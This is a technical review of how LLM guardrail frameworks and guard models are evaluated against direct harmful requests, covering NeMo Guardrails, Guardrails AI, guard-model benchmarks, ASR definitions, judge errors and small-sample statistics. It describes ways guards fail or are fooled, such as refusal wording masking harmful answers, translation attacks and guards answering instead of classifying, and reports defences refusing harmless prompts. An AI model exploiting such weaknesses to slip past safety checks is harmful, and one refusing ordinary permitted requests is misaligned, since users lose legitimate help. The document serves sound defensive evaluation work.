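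The developer attaches a validator to the user's messages to check them before the model answers. In an example from Guardrails AI, a message contains a name and an email address, so the validator for personal data fails it and the program raises an error. The same validator would pass the phishing request, which contains no personal data, but might block the worried customer who pastes in a suspicious text with a phone number in it. A toxicity validator would probably pass the phishing request too, since the request can be worded politely, so the bank would need a validator that covers fraud.

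A guardrail's effect depends on both the validator's verdict and the action taken when validation fails. Guardrails AI's *Use on fail actions* recommends raising an error for input validation, and offers "noop" for developers who want to log a failure without stopping the model. Under "noop", a validator could correctly flag the phishing request while the chat model still wrote the message. A tester who counted flags in the log would get a different block rate from one who read the replies.

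### The "is_safe" field

Guardrails AI also has an older purpose: making a model's output fit a fixed format. In 2024, Dong and colleagues wrote that the developer specified the format in XML, and the framework sent the model a corrective prompt whenever an answer did not fit. According to the Guardrails AI documentation, developers can now describe the format with Pydantic, a Python library for defining data structures.

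zihaoliu's comparison used Guardrails AI in this way. The format included a field named "is_safe", which had to be true or false, and a field for the answer. Here the chat model receives the phishing request with no check in front of it. It should write "false" in the field, and the system then blocks the response. For the question about fake texts it should write "true" and go on to answer. The framework verifies that the field holds a true or false value, and has no means of telling whether the value is correct. If the model writes "true" and then a finished phishing message, the output is valid and goes through.

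In zihaoliu's example output, the verdict comes before the answer. A language model writes from left to right, so it commits to "true" or "false" before there is an answer to judge. zihaoliu also argues that the forced choice pushes an unsure model towards "false" on harmless questions that sound dangerous. Guardrails AI's *Input validation* shows that a developer can add input validators to this kind of guard, which would check the request before it reaches the model. zihaoliu's article doesn't describe any such validator.

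### Guard models and thresholds

Meta built the original Llama Guard by fine-tuning a Llama 2 model of about seven billion parameters. According to Dong and colleagues, Llama Guard classifies the user's message and the chat model's answer under categories that the developer can specify. WildGuard, from the research institute AI2, judges whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is a refusal and whether the answer is harmful. An input check needs only the first judgement.

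The guard's prompt often contains the policy. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* reproduces the policy for Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard, the model used in NeMo's "content-safety" configuration. The policy lists 23 categories, from violence and malware to profanity and "unauthorized advice". The guard should return "unsafe" and the category fraud for the phishing request, and "safe" for the question about fake texts.

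Some guards return a score, and the framework blocks a request if its score is above a threshold. Geada's injection classifier, for example, has a threshold of .5. Suppose a guard gives the phishing request .90 and the customer's question .40. A threshold of .5 blocks only the phishing request, .3 blocks both, and .95 blocks neither. Moving the threshold has the same effect as moving a chat model's criterion (c), but improving discriminability (d') requires a better guard.

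Thresholds from different products are not on a common scale. For example, the sample settings in NVIDIA's reference use 0.5 for a toxicity validator from Guardrails AI and 0.1 for a safety check from Fiddler, but this difference does not make either one stricter. Guards that answer in words also have an implicit threshold, because the model normally writes whichever verdict it gives the higher probability.

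The frameworks also overlap. NeMo Guardrails has a built-in rail for Llama Guard and can run Guardrails AI validators inside its configuration, so the same check could appear in test reports under different product names. The table sorts the set-ups by what produces the verdict.

| Set-up | Source of the verdict | When it comes | Usual result for the phishing request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo self-check | A prompted language model, often the chat model | Before the answer | Stock refusal |
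| NeMo dialog rails | Similarity search, normally followed by a language model | Before the answer | The response that the developer's flow sets |
| Guardrails AI validator on messages | The validator's rule or classifier | Before the answer | An error, or whatever action the developer chose |
| Guardrails AI with "is_safe" | The chat model itself | As part of the answer | Block if the field is false |
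| Guard model as an input rail | A separately trained classifier | Before the answer | Stock refusal |

### When a comparison sets one prompt against another

In two of these set-ups, the self-check and the "is_safe" field, the model that checks the request can be the same one the guardrail protects. In that case, a test of a system prompt against a framework compares two ways of prompting one model. If the framework blocks more, it may be because its prompt contains a stricter policy, which the developer could have put in the system prompt.

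Scores for NeMo Guardrails are hard to interpret for the same reason. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) ran the framework with GPT-4o mini as its core model and reports F1 scores between .840 and .978 on five sets of attacks. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of harmful prompts that a check catches with the share of its blocks that are correct.) These scores reflect GPT-4o mini at least as much as NeMo, and another model could do much better or worse with the same configuration.

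A second prompt can still help. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) tested NeMo-style checks with Vicuna-13b, an early open chat model, and found that the model detected and refused more attacks but also produced more false positives. A lower threshold for flagging requests would produce this pattern, although the model's ability to tell attacks from harmless requests may also have changed.

The gain was much larger in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), which tested whether a model could spot malicious instructions planted in security logs. With the same model, sampling settings and classification prompt, the bare model caught 50 of 200 adversarial inputs and the version behind NeMo's rails caught 189. False alarms rose only from zero to 0.1%, so a lower threshold for flagging inputs cannot fully explain the gain. However, the bare model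 tended to answer "no" to any input that did not look obviously like an injection, which left a lot of room for improvement. There is less room with direct harmful requests, because current chat models already refuse most of them.

A tester can separate the effect of the policy's wording from the effect of the framework by also putting the self-check's policy in the system prompt. If the framework still does better, the separate call with its single task is probably helping. If the difference disappears, the policy's wording was responsible for it.

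A separately trained guard model adds a second detector, which may make different mistakes from the chat model's. Guard models and chat models are not sharply distinct, though, because most guard models are fine-tuned language models and some developers use ordinary chat models as guards. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems for supervising language models, includes Llama Guard 4 alongside Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It also includes OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the version trained for classification.

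Guard models can be sensitive to wording too. Young tested five of them on the same 1,445 prompts in seven templates. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only one percentage point, but ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. A guard model may therefore perform rather differently from its published results if a developer connects it through a framework and writes a new template for it.

### How guard models score on their own

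In Young's main test, from November 2025, the guards differed widely, mostly in how many harmful prompts they missed. The first two columns of figures below cover all 1,445 prompts, and the last two give accuracy on the 1,300 public prompts and the 145 new ones.

| Guard model | Harmless prompts allowed | Harmful prompts flagged | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.2% | 82.0% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
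| WildGuard-7B | 91.8% | 78.0% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 88.0% | 77.1% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 65.7% | 49.9% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 95.9% | 32.2% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 97.3% | 21.8% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Most of the harmful prompts were jailbreaks, so the second column is a poor measure of how the guards handle direct requests. A better measure is JailbreakBench, a public set of plainly worded harmful requests and harmless counterparts. Across all the guards together, between 7.8% and 24.4% of its harmful requests got through, depending on the category, compared with about 45% of the prompts in the two jailbreak collections. The best guards presumably did better than the average on direct requests, but the Claude models discussed earlier gave harmful help on only 3% to 5% of Anthropic's direct requests, though with different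 prompts and a different grading method.

Young recommends judging guards mainly by how well they hold up on new prompts. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B does best by that standard, with a gap of 6.5 points between its accuracy on new prompts and on the others. This is a weak recommendation, because the model was right on only about half of the prompts in either group and refused 25.7% of harmless prompts. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 called for a block, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 93% on them.

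The mix of prompts also exaggerates some of the gaps. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the new ones, so a guard that allows nearly everything scores much better on the public part. Young's totals imply that Llama Guard 3 8B flagged about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so its 26-point gap in accuracy almost disappears when only harmful prompts are counted. Qwen3Guard still has a large gap, because by the same calculation it flagged about 90% of the harmful public prompts and 29% to 36% of the harmful new ones.

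Some replies contained no verdict. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B correctly flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and wrongly allowed 12.5%, which apparently leaves more than a third without a usable classification. A framework using this guard would stop about 87% of the harmful prompts if it blocked requests whenever the verdict was unreadable, but about 50% if it let those requests through. The missing verdicts were partly due to what Young calls "helpful mode", in which the guard answered the request instead of classifying it. This happened in 11.1% of this model's responses and 13.6% of those from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B. Young considers it especially dangerous because a defensive tool is producing harmful text. In an ordinary input check, the framework never shows the guard's reply to the user, so the practical danger lies more in how the framework interprets that reply.

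### The Artificial Analysis benchmark

Artificial Analysis tested a newer set of guards in 2026, in partnership with NVIDIA. NVIDIA makes several of the models tested, and Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently. All the guards received one set of 7,232 prompts. ToxicChat supplied 5,083 of them, WildGuardTest 1,699 and XSTest the other 450. The headline score averages the F1 scores on the three sets, weighting each set equally.

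Artificial Analysis gave the guards different instructions depending on their design. Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard used their built-in templates, and WildGuard used the prompt that AI2 publishes. Granite Guardian, ShieldGemma and gpt-oss-safeguard need a policy from the user, so Artificial Analysis wrote a broad one for each type of model. Its guideline for ShieldGemma goes beyond the four categories that Google advertises for the model, so a low ShieldGemma score could mean that the guard is weak or that it had to apply an unfamiliar policy. A bank with a narrower policy might get different results.

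F1 also depends heavily on how many of the prompts are harmful. A hypothetical guard that catches 80% of harmful prompts and allows 95% of harmless ones would have an F1 of about .86 on XSTest, where 200 of 450 prompts are unsafe. With the same error rates, it would score about .65 on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot messages of which only about 7% are toxic, because nearly half the messages it blocked would be harmless. Averaging F1 across the sets hides this difference, so Artificial Analysis also reports recall (the share of unsafe prompts caught) and specificity (the share of safe prompts allowed). Those two figures are more useful to a developer than the headline score.

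Plain accuracy can mislead even more. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety filter was 98.3% accurate on data from outside the usual test collections but caught only 58.5% of the attacks. Both figures can be right when harmless prompts greatly outnumber attacks.

The benchmark's datasets are public and date from 2023 and 2024, so contamination is possible here too. AI2 built both WildGuard and WildGuardTest, which may favour WildGuard on that part of the benchmark. ToxicChat's labels cover toxicity and jailbreaking, which overlap only partly with direct requests for harmful help.

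### Why an accurate guard may add little protection

Neither benchmark placed a chat model behind the guard. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, an overview of guardrails against jailbreaks, set out why that matters. An attack on a protected system succeeds only if the guard allows it and the chat model then produces harmful content. They therefore keep two measures apart. The pass guardrail rate is the share of harmful requests that the guard lets through. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share that ends in a harmful answer from the whole system. For an input check, the two are related as follows:

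ASR = pass guardrail rate × share of the passed requests that the model answers harmfully

A guard benchmark gives only the first factor. The second depends on the chat model and on which requests the guard misses. Suppose a bank sends 1,000 direct harmful requests to a chat model that gives harmful answers to 50 of them, an ASR of 5%. It then adds a guard that blocks 900 of the 1,000. If the guard's misses are unrelated to the model's failures, about five of the 50 still get through, and the ASR falls to 0.5%. The ASR stays at 5% if the 100 requests the guard misses include all 50, and falls to zero if they include none of them.

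A less accurate guard could protect this assistant better. If it blocked only 200 of the 1,000 requests, but those included all 50 that the chat model would otherwise answer, the ASR would fall to zero. The guard and the chat model could plausibly miss the same harmful requests when they learned from similar examples, especially when the guard is the chat model under another prompt. To measure how much their mistakes overlap, a tester has to send the blocked requests to the chat model without the guard and see which ones it answers.

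## How blocks are counted and attack success rates computed

Testers must sort replies into blocks, refusals and harmful answers before they can calculate any rates. Published tests sort them differently and often use the same name for different measures. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on attempts to get harmful output from language models. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, but only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

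### The basic fractions

For a test made up of direct harmful requests, the main measures are:

block rate = requests that a guardrail or filter stopped / harmful requests sent

refusal rate = requests that the chat model refused / harmful requests sent

ASR = requests that received a harmful answer / harmful requests sent

Many reports count the model's own refusals as blocks. For example, zihaoliu writes that the system prompt "blocked" 108 of 110 direct requests, but that set-up had no guardrail, so the blocks must have been refusals by the model. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) counts a harmless request as refused if either the model refuses it or a guard flags it. The recall figures from Artificial Analysis include only blocks by the guards, because the guards were tested without a chat model.

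Subtracting the block rate from 100% gives the ASR only if every request that gets past the guardrail receives a harmful answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put a filter for unlikely-looking text in front of Vicuna-7B. The filter blocked none of 100 direct harmful requests, so subtraction would give an ASR of 100%, but only 7% received harmful answers, the same share as with no filter.

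### A worked example

Suppose the bank puts an input check in front of its assistant and sends 100 direct harmful requests through it. The table gives invented results and shows which outcomes count as a successful attack under three definitions.

| Outcome | Requests | Guardrail did not block | Neither blocked nor refused | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail block | 40 | no | no | no |
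| Model refusal | 35 | yes | no | no |
| Clarifying question | 6 | yes | yes | no |
| Safe partial help | 8 | yes | yes | no |
| Harmful answer | 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Technical error | 6 | yes | no | no |
| "Success rate" | 100 | 60% | 19% | 5% |

The 60% is the share of requests that the guardrail failed to stop. The 19% includes every reply that wasn't a refusal, even when the assistant only asked what the text message was for. Only the 5% measures harmful help. The bank could also report a block rate of 40% for the same run, or 75% if it added the model's refusals.

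Clarifying questions and errors are the easiest outcomes to reclassify. According to Gupta and Tanwisuth, standard evaluations often score clarifying questions as refusals, which would lower the 19% attack success rate to 13%. The table counts errors as stopped requests, but a script that only checks for refusal phrases would find none in an empty reply and could count it as a success, raising the 19% to 25%. Dropping the errors would leave 94 requests and raise the rate of harmful answers slightly, to 5.3%.

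Another possible denominator is the 60 requests that the guardrail did not block. Five harmful answers out of 60 is 8.3%, a legitimate measure of the model's behaviour on what the guardrail lets through, but one that can rise when the guardrail improves. If the guardrail also blocked 30 of the requests that the model already refuses, the same five harmful answers would be 16.7% of the remaining 30 requests, although the bank's customers would be no worse off.

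### One attempt or many

A chat model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Many tests therefore send each request several times and count it as a success if any reply is harmful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that such an ASR is a fraction of requests, not of replies. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

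1 − (1 − p)^K

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% with one attempt and about 60% with 90. The model is equally vulnerable in both cases, and the second figure is higher only because the tester made more attempts.

The gap between per-question and per-reply success rates can be large on direct requests too. Under Meta's full safety prompt, Mistral's first model replied 20 times to each of Zheng and colleagues' harmful questions. It complied at least once with 20% of the questions, but only about 2.4% of its replies were compliant.

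Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2-7B 50 undisguised AdvBench requests. It gave no harmful answers when they sent each request once. When they sent each one 100 times at a common default setting for randomness, a model judge found at least one harmful answer to half of the requests. They put the figure at about 42% from their own informal reading. Since one harmful answer was enough to count a request, the judge's figure could reflect as few as 25 harmful replies out of 5,000.

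A bank worried about a persistent fraudster may want the attack success rate over many attempts, while the rate per reply is closer to what an ordinary visitor would see. In either case, two defences are comparable only if the tester made the same number of attempts against each.

### Matching the guardrail's own text

A script can mistake the model's own refusals for guardrail blocks. Blocks should be the easiest outcome to count, because the framework normally returns a fixed sentence, but that sentence is usually written to sound like a polite chat model. NeMo's is "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that", and the model behind it may well write "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". A script that checks only the opening words, or accepts any text similar enough to the fixed sentence, will count both as blocks. In the invented test, if 30 of the model's 35 refusals began this way, the script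 would count 70 blocks instead of 40. The total number of stopped requests would stay the same, so the mistake would not show in the headline result.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, avoid this by counting a reply as a block only if the whole reply matches the guardrail's fixed text exactly. In their set-up, the model never receives a blocked request and the guardrail's text replaces its reply, so no request can be both a block and a refusal. Testers can also apply the method to saved replies without running the model again.

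Exact matching misses blocks if the framework translates the guardrail's fixed refusal sentence or a developer changes it during the test. It also counts the model's own refusals as blocks if the system prompt instructs the model to refuse in the same words. A Guardrails AI validator that raises an error may leave no sentence to match. The framework's log is more reliable where one exists. Otherwise, a tester can replace the fixed sentence with a code that no model is likely to write.

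Exact matching also does not identify blocks by a provider's filter. Zhang and colleagues account for such filters by counting empty replies as refusals. This is reasonable only for an overall count of stopped requests.

### Refusal word lists

One way to recognise the model's own refusals is to search each reply for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". A reply with none of the phrases counts as a successful attack. The search takes almost no computation and always gives the same result for the same reply, so it is practical for very large tests. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applies a list of 30 phrases to about 215,000 replies.

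The results depend on which list of refusal phrases is used. One list that Wan and colleagues tested has 37 phrases, including "Hello!", "never" and "is not", so a finished phishing message warning a customer that their account "is not secure" would count as a refusal. A clarifying question with none of the phrases would count as a successful attack. Matching is case-sensitive for the 37-phrase list but not for the 30-phrase list. The test with the 30-phrase list also treats provider blocks and API errors as refusals, and does not count replies of fewer than ten characters as successes.

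Nguyen and colleagues found the widest gap between scoring methods when they translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack's ASR was 96.0% when scored with a word list, but 2.7% when a model graded the replies for useful harmful content. Many of the "successes" were just translations. In 31 of its 50 final replies, Vicuna translated the request back into English instead of carrying it out.

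The gap was much smaller for requests in plain English. With one attempt per request, Vicuna's ASR was 30% by the word list and 24% by the grading model. Qwen3-8B's was 8% and 0%, and Llama 2's was 0% by both methods. Word lists seem to work reasonably well when a model either refuses in standard phrases or plainly complies, which is common with direct requests. They are less reliable for newer models that redirect the user or offer safe help without apologising.

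A reply that a word list correctly counts as a non-refusal may still be harmless. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026), a co-author read 40 randomly chosen replies that the paper's 14-pattern list had recorded as answers to harmful prompts, and found 34 of them harmful. By the list's count, the small model in that test answered 73.2% of the harmful prompts with no guardrail, so a rough correction would put its ASR at about 62%. The sample is small, though, and the true share of harmful replies among the recorded answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%.

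### Classifiers and models as judges

Reading every reply by hand is slow, so many testers use a trained classifier or a general chat model as the judge. Wan and colleagues compared eight automatic methods on the same 1,040 replies from two older Llama models. The requests came from AdvBench, with a machine-generated string added to weaken the models' refusals. One of the researchers labelled the replies by hand and found 48 successful attacks. The table compares six of the methods with those labels and gives the ASR calculated from the counts.

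| Method | Harmful replies missed (of 48) | Other replies counted as harmful (of 992) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | 4.6% |
| List of 37 phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o, harm score from 1 to 5 | 16 | 16 | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 9 | 8 | 4.5% |

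The GPT-4o score gives the same ASR as the human labels, although it missed a third of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged an equal number of harmless ones. A plausible ASR is therefore weak evidence that a judge labels replies correctly. The errors can also favour one model over another. OpenAI's filter received only the replies and flagged many refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons. Most of the harmful Llama 3 replies that the HarmBench classifier missed were fake news and similar misinformation. As a result, the filter made Llama 3 look more vulnerable than Llama 2 and the classifier made it look less vulnerable, while the human labels showed little difference.

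False alarms matter most when nearly all replies are refusals, as they are when a strong model receives direct requests. The measured rate works out as follows:

measured ASR = true ASR × share of harmful replies caught + (1 − true ASR) × share of other replies counted as harmful

In the table, the word list caught 85% of the harmful replies and wrongly counted 2.7% of the others as harmful. At those rates, a model with a true ASR of 0.5% would appear to have an ASR of about 3.1%, and most of the counted successes would be mistakes. The real error could be smaller, because ordinary refusals of plain requests may be easier to judge than these replies. Still, a tester who finds only a few successes should read them all.

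Some judges detect little more than the absence of a refusal. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that a yes/no judge flagged 61% to 70% of replies to harmless, plainly worded prompts as successful attacks. The judge must have been reacting to something other than harm, most likely the model's willingness to answer. Testers can check their own judge for this by giving it ordinary questions with helpful answers.

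The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent identical prompts to a judge twice, with its randomness setting at zero, and the verdict on harm changed in 4.7% of 6,474 pairs. They therefore had it judge each reply five times and took the majority verdict. This reduces the effect of random variation, but it may not help when a judge consistently misclassifies a type of reply.

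### Judges that refuse

A judge model trained to refuse may decline to read the harmful text it has to assess. This happened on 240 of the 8,003 replies in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests. None of the 240 was a refusal by the model under test, and a second judge from another developer found 167 of them harmful. Counting the judge's refusals as safe replies would have understated the ASR by 7 to 9 points for every defence except the guard model. Most of these cases came from disguised requests, so the effect on a test of direct requests would probably be smaller.

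The problem did not affect the guard model, because it blocked nearly everything before a reply reached the judge. Its ASR would have stayed at 3%, while the undefended model's would have fallen from 74% to 66%. A mistake that seems to affect every defence equally can therefore make a good guardrail look less useful than it is.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) avoids most judge refusals by using a judge without the usual safety training. Another option is to record each refusal as a missing verdict and send the reply being judged to a second judge or a person.

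A judge's reply that the scoring program cannot parse causes a similar problem. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), the program searches the judge's output for a particular phrase and records "not a refusal" if the phrase is missing. It doesn't log these failures, so the researchers cannot tell how many there were. The failures make the model appear to refuse less often, whereas counting a judge's refusal as safe makes the ASR look lower.

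### When refusal wording hides a harmful answer

Testers often use guard models as judges, because many can classify both requests and answers. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that adding refusal wording to a harmful answer can change a guard's verdict from harmful to safe, even though the harmful content stays the same. The effect appeared in several families of guard models, and smaller versions were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family.

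The likely cause is the training data. One public set used to train guards contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled "unharmful". These examples do little to teach a guard that a reply can open with an apology and still give harmful help. Guards trained on a wider variety of safe replies were less affected, which supports this explanation, although the guards differ in other ways too.

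Mixed replies occur in ordinary tests. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, partially refused the question about injecting a drug. A word list would probably score such a reply as a refusal, and a guard model with this weakness might do the same, so agreement between the two methods is weak evidence that the score is correct. Testers can check for this mistake by having a person read a sample of replies that contain both a refusal and a substantial amount of other text.

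### Graded harm scores

A yes/no verdict treats a vague hint and a complete set of instructions alike. StrongREJECT, a widely used scoring method, asks the judge whether the model refused and then rates the reply from 1 to 5 for how specific (s) and how convincing (v) it is. As Nguyen and colleagues give the formula, with r equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, the score is:

score = (1 − r) × (s + v − 2) / 8

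A refusal scores 0, a reply rated 3 on both scales scores 0.5, and a reply rated 5 on both scores 1. A reply could also score low without being a refusal, for example if the bank's assistant wrote a phishing message too clumsy for any customer to believe. The score measures the quality of the reply, not the harm it would do, so excellent help with a minor offence could score higher than poor help with a serious one.

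To calculate an ASR, the tester still has to choose a cut-off. Nguyen and colleagues count scores above .5 as successes, so the reply with two middling ratings narrowly misses. In Wan and colleagues' test, the 1-to-5 harm score gave an ASR of 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% when only 5s did. Another judge, which scored replies from 0 to 10, gave an ASR between 5.6% and 6.2% whatever the cut-off, because most of its scores were close to one end of the scale. Publishing the distribution of scores would let readers see how much the cut-off affects the ASR.

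Breaking the judgement into parts seems to help. Mu tested six methods against human labels on two sets of replies, using the same judge model for the five that needed one. JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores each part of the answer, agreed with the labels 92.3% and 95.2% of the time. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%. A single-verdict judge from JailbreakBench did worse. On the set that excluded refusals, more than a third of the replies it counted as successes were failures by the human labels. The team behind JADES also created one of the two sets, which could have favoured it, but JADES came first on the other set too.

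### The limits of human labels

All these error rates treat human labels as correct, but people also disagree about harm. Wan and colleagues' labeller counted steps towards hacking or making a weapon as harmful even if they might not work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. Another labeller could reasonably have drawn the line elsewhere. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, a person read 618 replies, most of them chosen because they were difficult for the automatic judge, and called 494 harmful, compared with 402 under the automatic verdicts.

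*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares a system of three automatic judges with human labels on 600 attempted attacks. They agreed on 89.0%, but a good average across topics can hide poor results in the area where a mistake would be most serious. The automatic system missed 33% of the attacks that people had marked as successful in biology, compared with 11.4% in cybersecurity. The human labellers were experienced in testing models for harmful output but were not specialists in these subjects, so some of the biology labels may be wrong.

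### How the test set affects the score

AdvBench was the most reused test set in Wan and colleagues' review, and its requests are unusually blatant. Cognetti and Krishnamachari's guard, Jev, gave AdvBench requests an average harmfulness score of .98 out of 1, compared with .87 for the unsafe prompts in XSTest. With the guard in place, 2 of the 520 AdvBench requests received an answer (0.4%), compared with 15 of the 200 from XSTest (7.5%). The combined rate is 2.4%, which mainly reflects how many prompts came from each set.

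Almost any defence blocks prompts this obvious. In zihaoliu's comparison, the three set-ups stopped 108, 110 and 110 of the 110 direct requests, so they differ by only two replies. GPT-5 judged the replies, and its confidence score was below .7 for roughly 8% to 14% of verdicts across all the prompts. Most of those low-confidence verdicts may have been on other kinds of prompt, but even a couple on direct requests could erase the difference if they were wrong.

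AdvBench also contains many near-duplicates. A guard that blocks one request for bomb-making instructions will probably block the others too, so the 520 prompts provide less evidence than 520 distinct requests would. Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of 50 requests chosen to avoid near-duplicates.

Young suspects that guard models were trained on the public test prompts, and the chat model may have been too. If both were, the test would overstate how often the model refuses and how often the guard blocks requests. A tester can reduce the problem by writing new requests that are as direct as the old ones.

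Finally, some requests are missing from the results. zihaoliu's test included 250 harmless prompts, but the result for NeMo Guardrails covers only 241. Guardrails AI failed on 1.6% of requests, when the API returned something unexpected. NeMo retried failed calls up to five times and finished with no errors. Dropping failures doesn't bias the results if they occur at random, but errors caused by a provider filter may be more common on the most harmful requests.

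The safest approach is to keep every request in the total and report a range. In the bank's invented test, the ASR is 5% if none of the six failed requests would have received a harmful answer, and 11% if all six would have.

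## Tests that put system prompts and guardrails side by side

Few published tests send the same direct harmful requests to a model with a safety system prompt and to the same model behind a guardrail framework. The March 2026 comparison by zihaoliu most closely matches the choice a developer faces. It found almost no difference on direct requests, but the test was too small to rule out a difference.

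### Two answers out of 110

zihaoliu sent 500 prompts to each of three set-ups built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5 judged every reply. One set-up relied on a system prompt that listed prohibitions in XML tags, and the other two used NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI respectively. Of these prompts, 110 were direct harmful requests, including standard ones from HEx-PHI and HarmBench. Two of the 110 succeeded against the system prompt (1.8%), and none succeeded against either framework. zihaoliu considers the gap negligible and advises developers who worry only about direct requests not to spend money on a framework.

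The gap could easily be due to chance. For two successes in 110, the Wilson interval, a common margin of error for small proportions, runs from about 0.5% to 6.4%. With no successes in 110, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.3%.

If all three set-ups received the same requests, as seems likely, a paired test is more suitable. It uses only the two requests whose outcomes differed between the system prompt and the framework, and leaves out the 108 whose outcomes were the same. The framework did better on both. If the two defences were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one, so both would favour the same one half the time. The p-value is therefore .5, far above the usual cut-off of .05.

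Five differences in the same direction would give a p-value of about .06, and six would give 2 × (1/2)^6, or about .03. At two differences per 110 requests, a tester would expect six in about 330 requests, the number HEx-PHI alone contained at its release. The chance of finding six or more in that many requests would be only slightly above 50%. A tester would need about 435 requests for an 80% chance.

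The test is equally weak evidence that the frameworks add nothing. The system prompt could still let through six harmful answers in every 100 requests and a framework could stop nearly all of them, an improvement a bank might well pay for.

A second run of the same set-up might also have given a different count. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated 700 prompts with the model's random word choice turned off, and 6.3% of the replies still changed. Many of those changes would not affect a verdict on harm, but two changed verdicts would be enough to erase the difference in zihaoliu's test.

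### The missing baseline

zihaoliu writes that Sonnet 4.5 refuses these requests on its own and that a strong system prompt eliminates the remaining edge cases. The results cannot support either claim, because the article reports no set-up without a system prompt. The two successful attacks also came with the system prompt in place, so the prompt did not eliminate every edge case.

Anthropic's tests of newer Claude models give a rough idea of what the missing baseline might have shown. If Sonnet 4.5 also gave harmful help on 3% to 5% of direct requests, 110 such requests with no system prompt would produce three to six harmful answers. A drop from six to two would suggest that the prompt helped, but with so few requests it would not be statistically significant. zihaoliu waited 40 seconds between requests to stay within the API's limits, so running this baseline would have taken a little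 over an hour.

The article also doesn't state whether the two frameworks ran with the same system prompt, so the test may measure either the effect of adding a framework to the prompt or the effect of replacing the prompt with one. To measure both, the bank would need to run its requests through four set-ups: no defence, the system prompt alone, the guardrail alone, and both together.

The number of indirect attacks is also uncertain. zihaoliu mentions 250 indirect attacks and 250 harmless prompts, but adding the 110 direct requests makes 610 prompts instead of 500. zihaoliu also describes an even split between attacks and harmless prompts, which would leave only 140 indirect attacks. The published percentages don't fit 250 either, since zihaoliu reports 28.9%, while 72 successes out of 250 is 28.8% and 73 is 29.2%. They do fit 142 or 143 attacks, so 250 may be the approximate total of direct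 and indirect attacks.

Of the roughly 140 indirect attacks, which hid instructions in emails, 28.9% got past the system prompt, 31.0% past Guardrails AI and 10.5% past NeMo Guardrails. NeMo's advantage is large enough to be real even with this few attacks, but it is weak evidence of how NeMo compares on direct requests.

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) includes a baseline with no defence and sorts replies into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. However, it describes its test set as the 250 unsafe queries in XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. If the researchers used the 250 safe prompts by mistake, a defence that appeared to stop harmful requests would have been refusing harmless ones.

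### A refusal prompt and a guard model on Vicuna

The layered-safeguards study by Alotaibi and Ahmed, from August 2026, compares a system prompt and a guard model against a baseline with no defence. It is mainly about disguised requests, but the researchers also sent the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench in their original wording. The main chat model was Vicuna-7B. The system prompt was fixed and designed to make the model more willing to refuse. The guard model had eight billion parameters, slightly more than the chat model, and checked both the request and the answer. The researchers also tested two probes that read the chat model's internal activity, one in its early layers and one in its middle layers.

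| Defence | Plain harmful requests blocked | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, disguised requests | Harmless requests unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7% | 74% | 8% |
| Refusal prompt | – | 3% | 75% | 39% |
| Guard model | 98% | 0% | 3% | 26% |
| Middle-layer probe | 89% | 3% | 73% | 26% |
| Early-layer probe | 21% | 3% | 75% | 15% |

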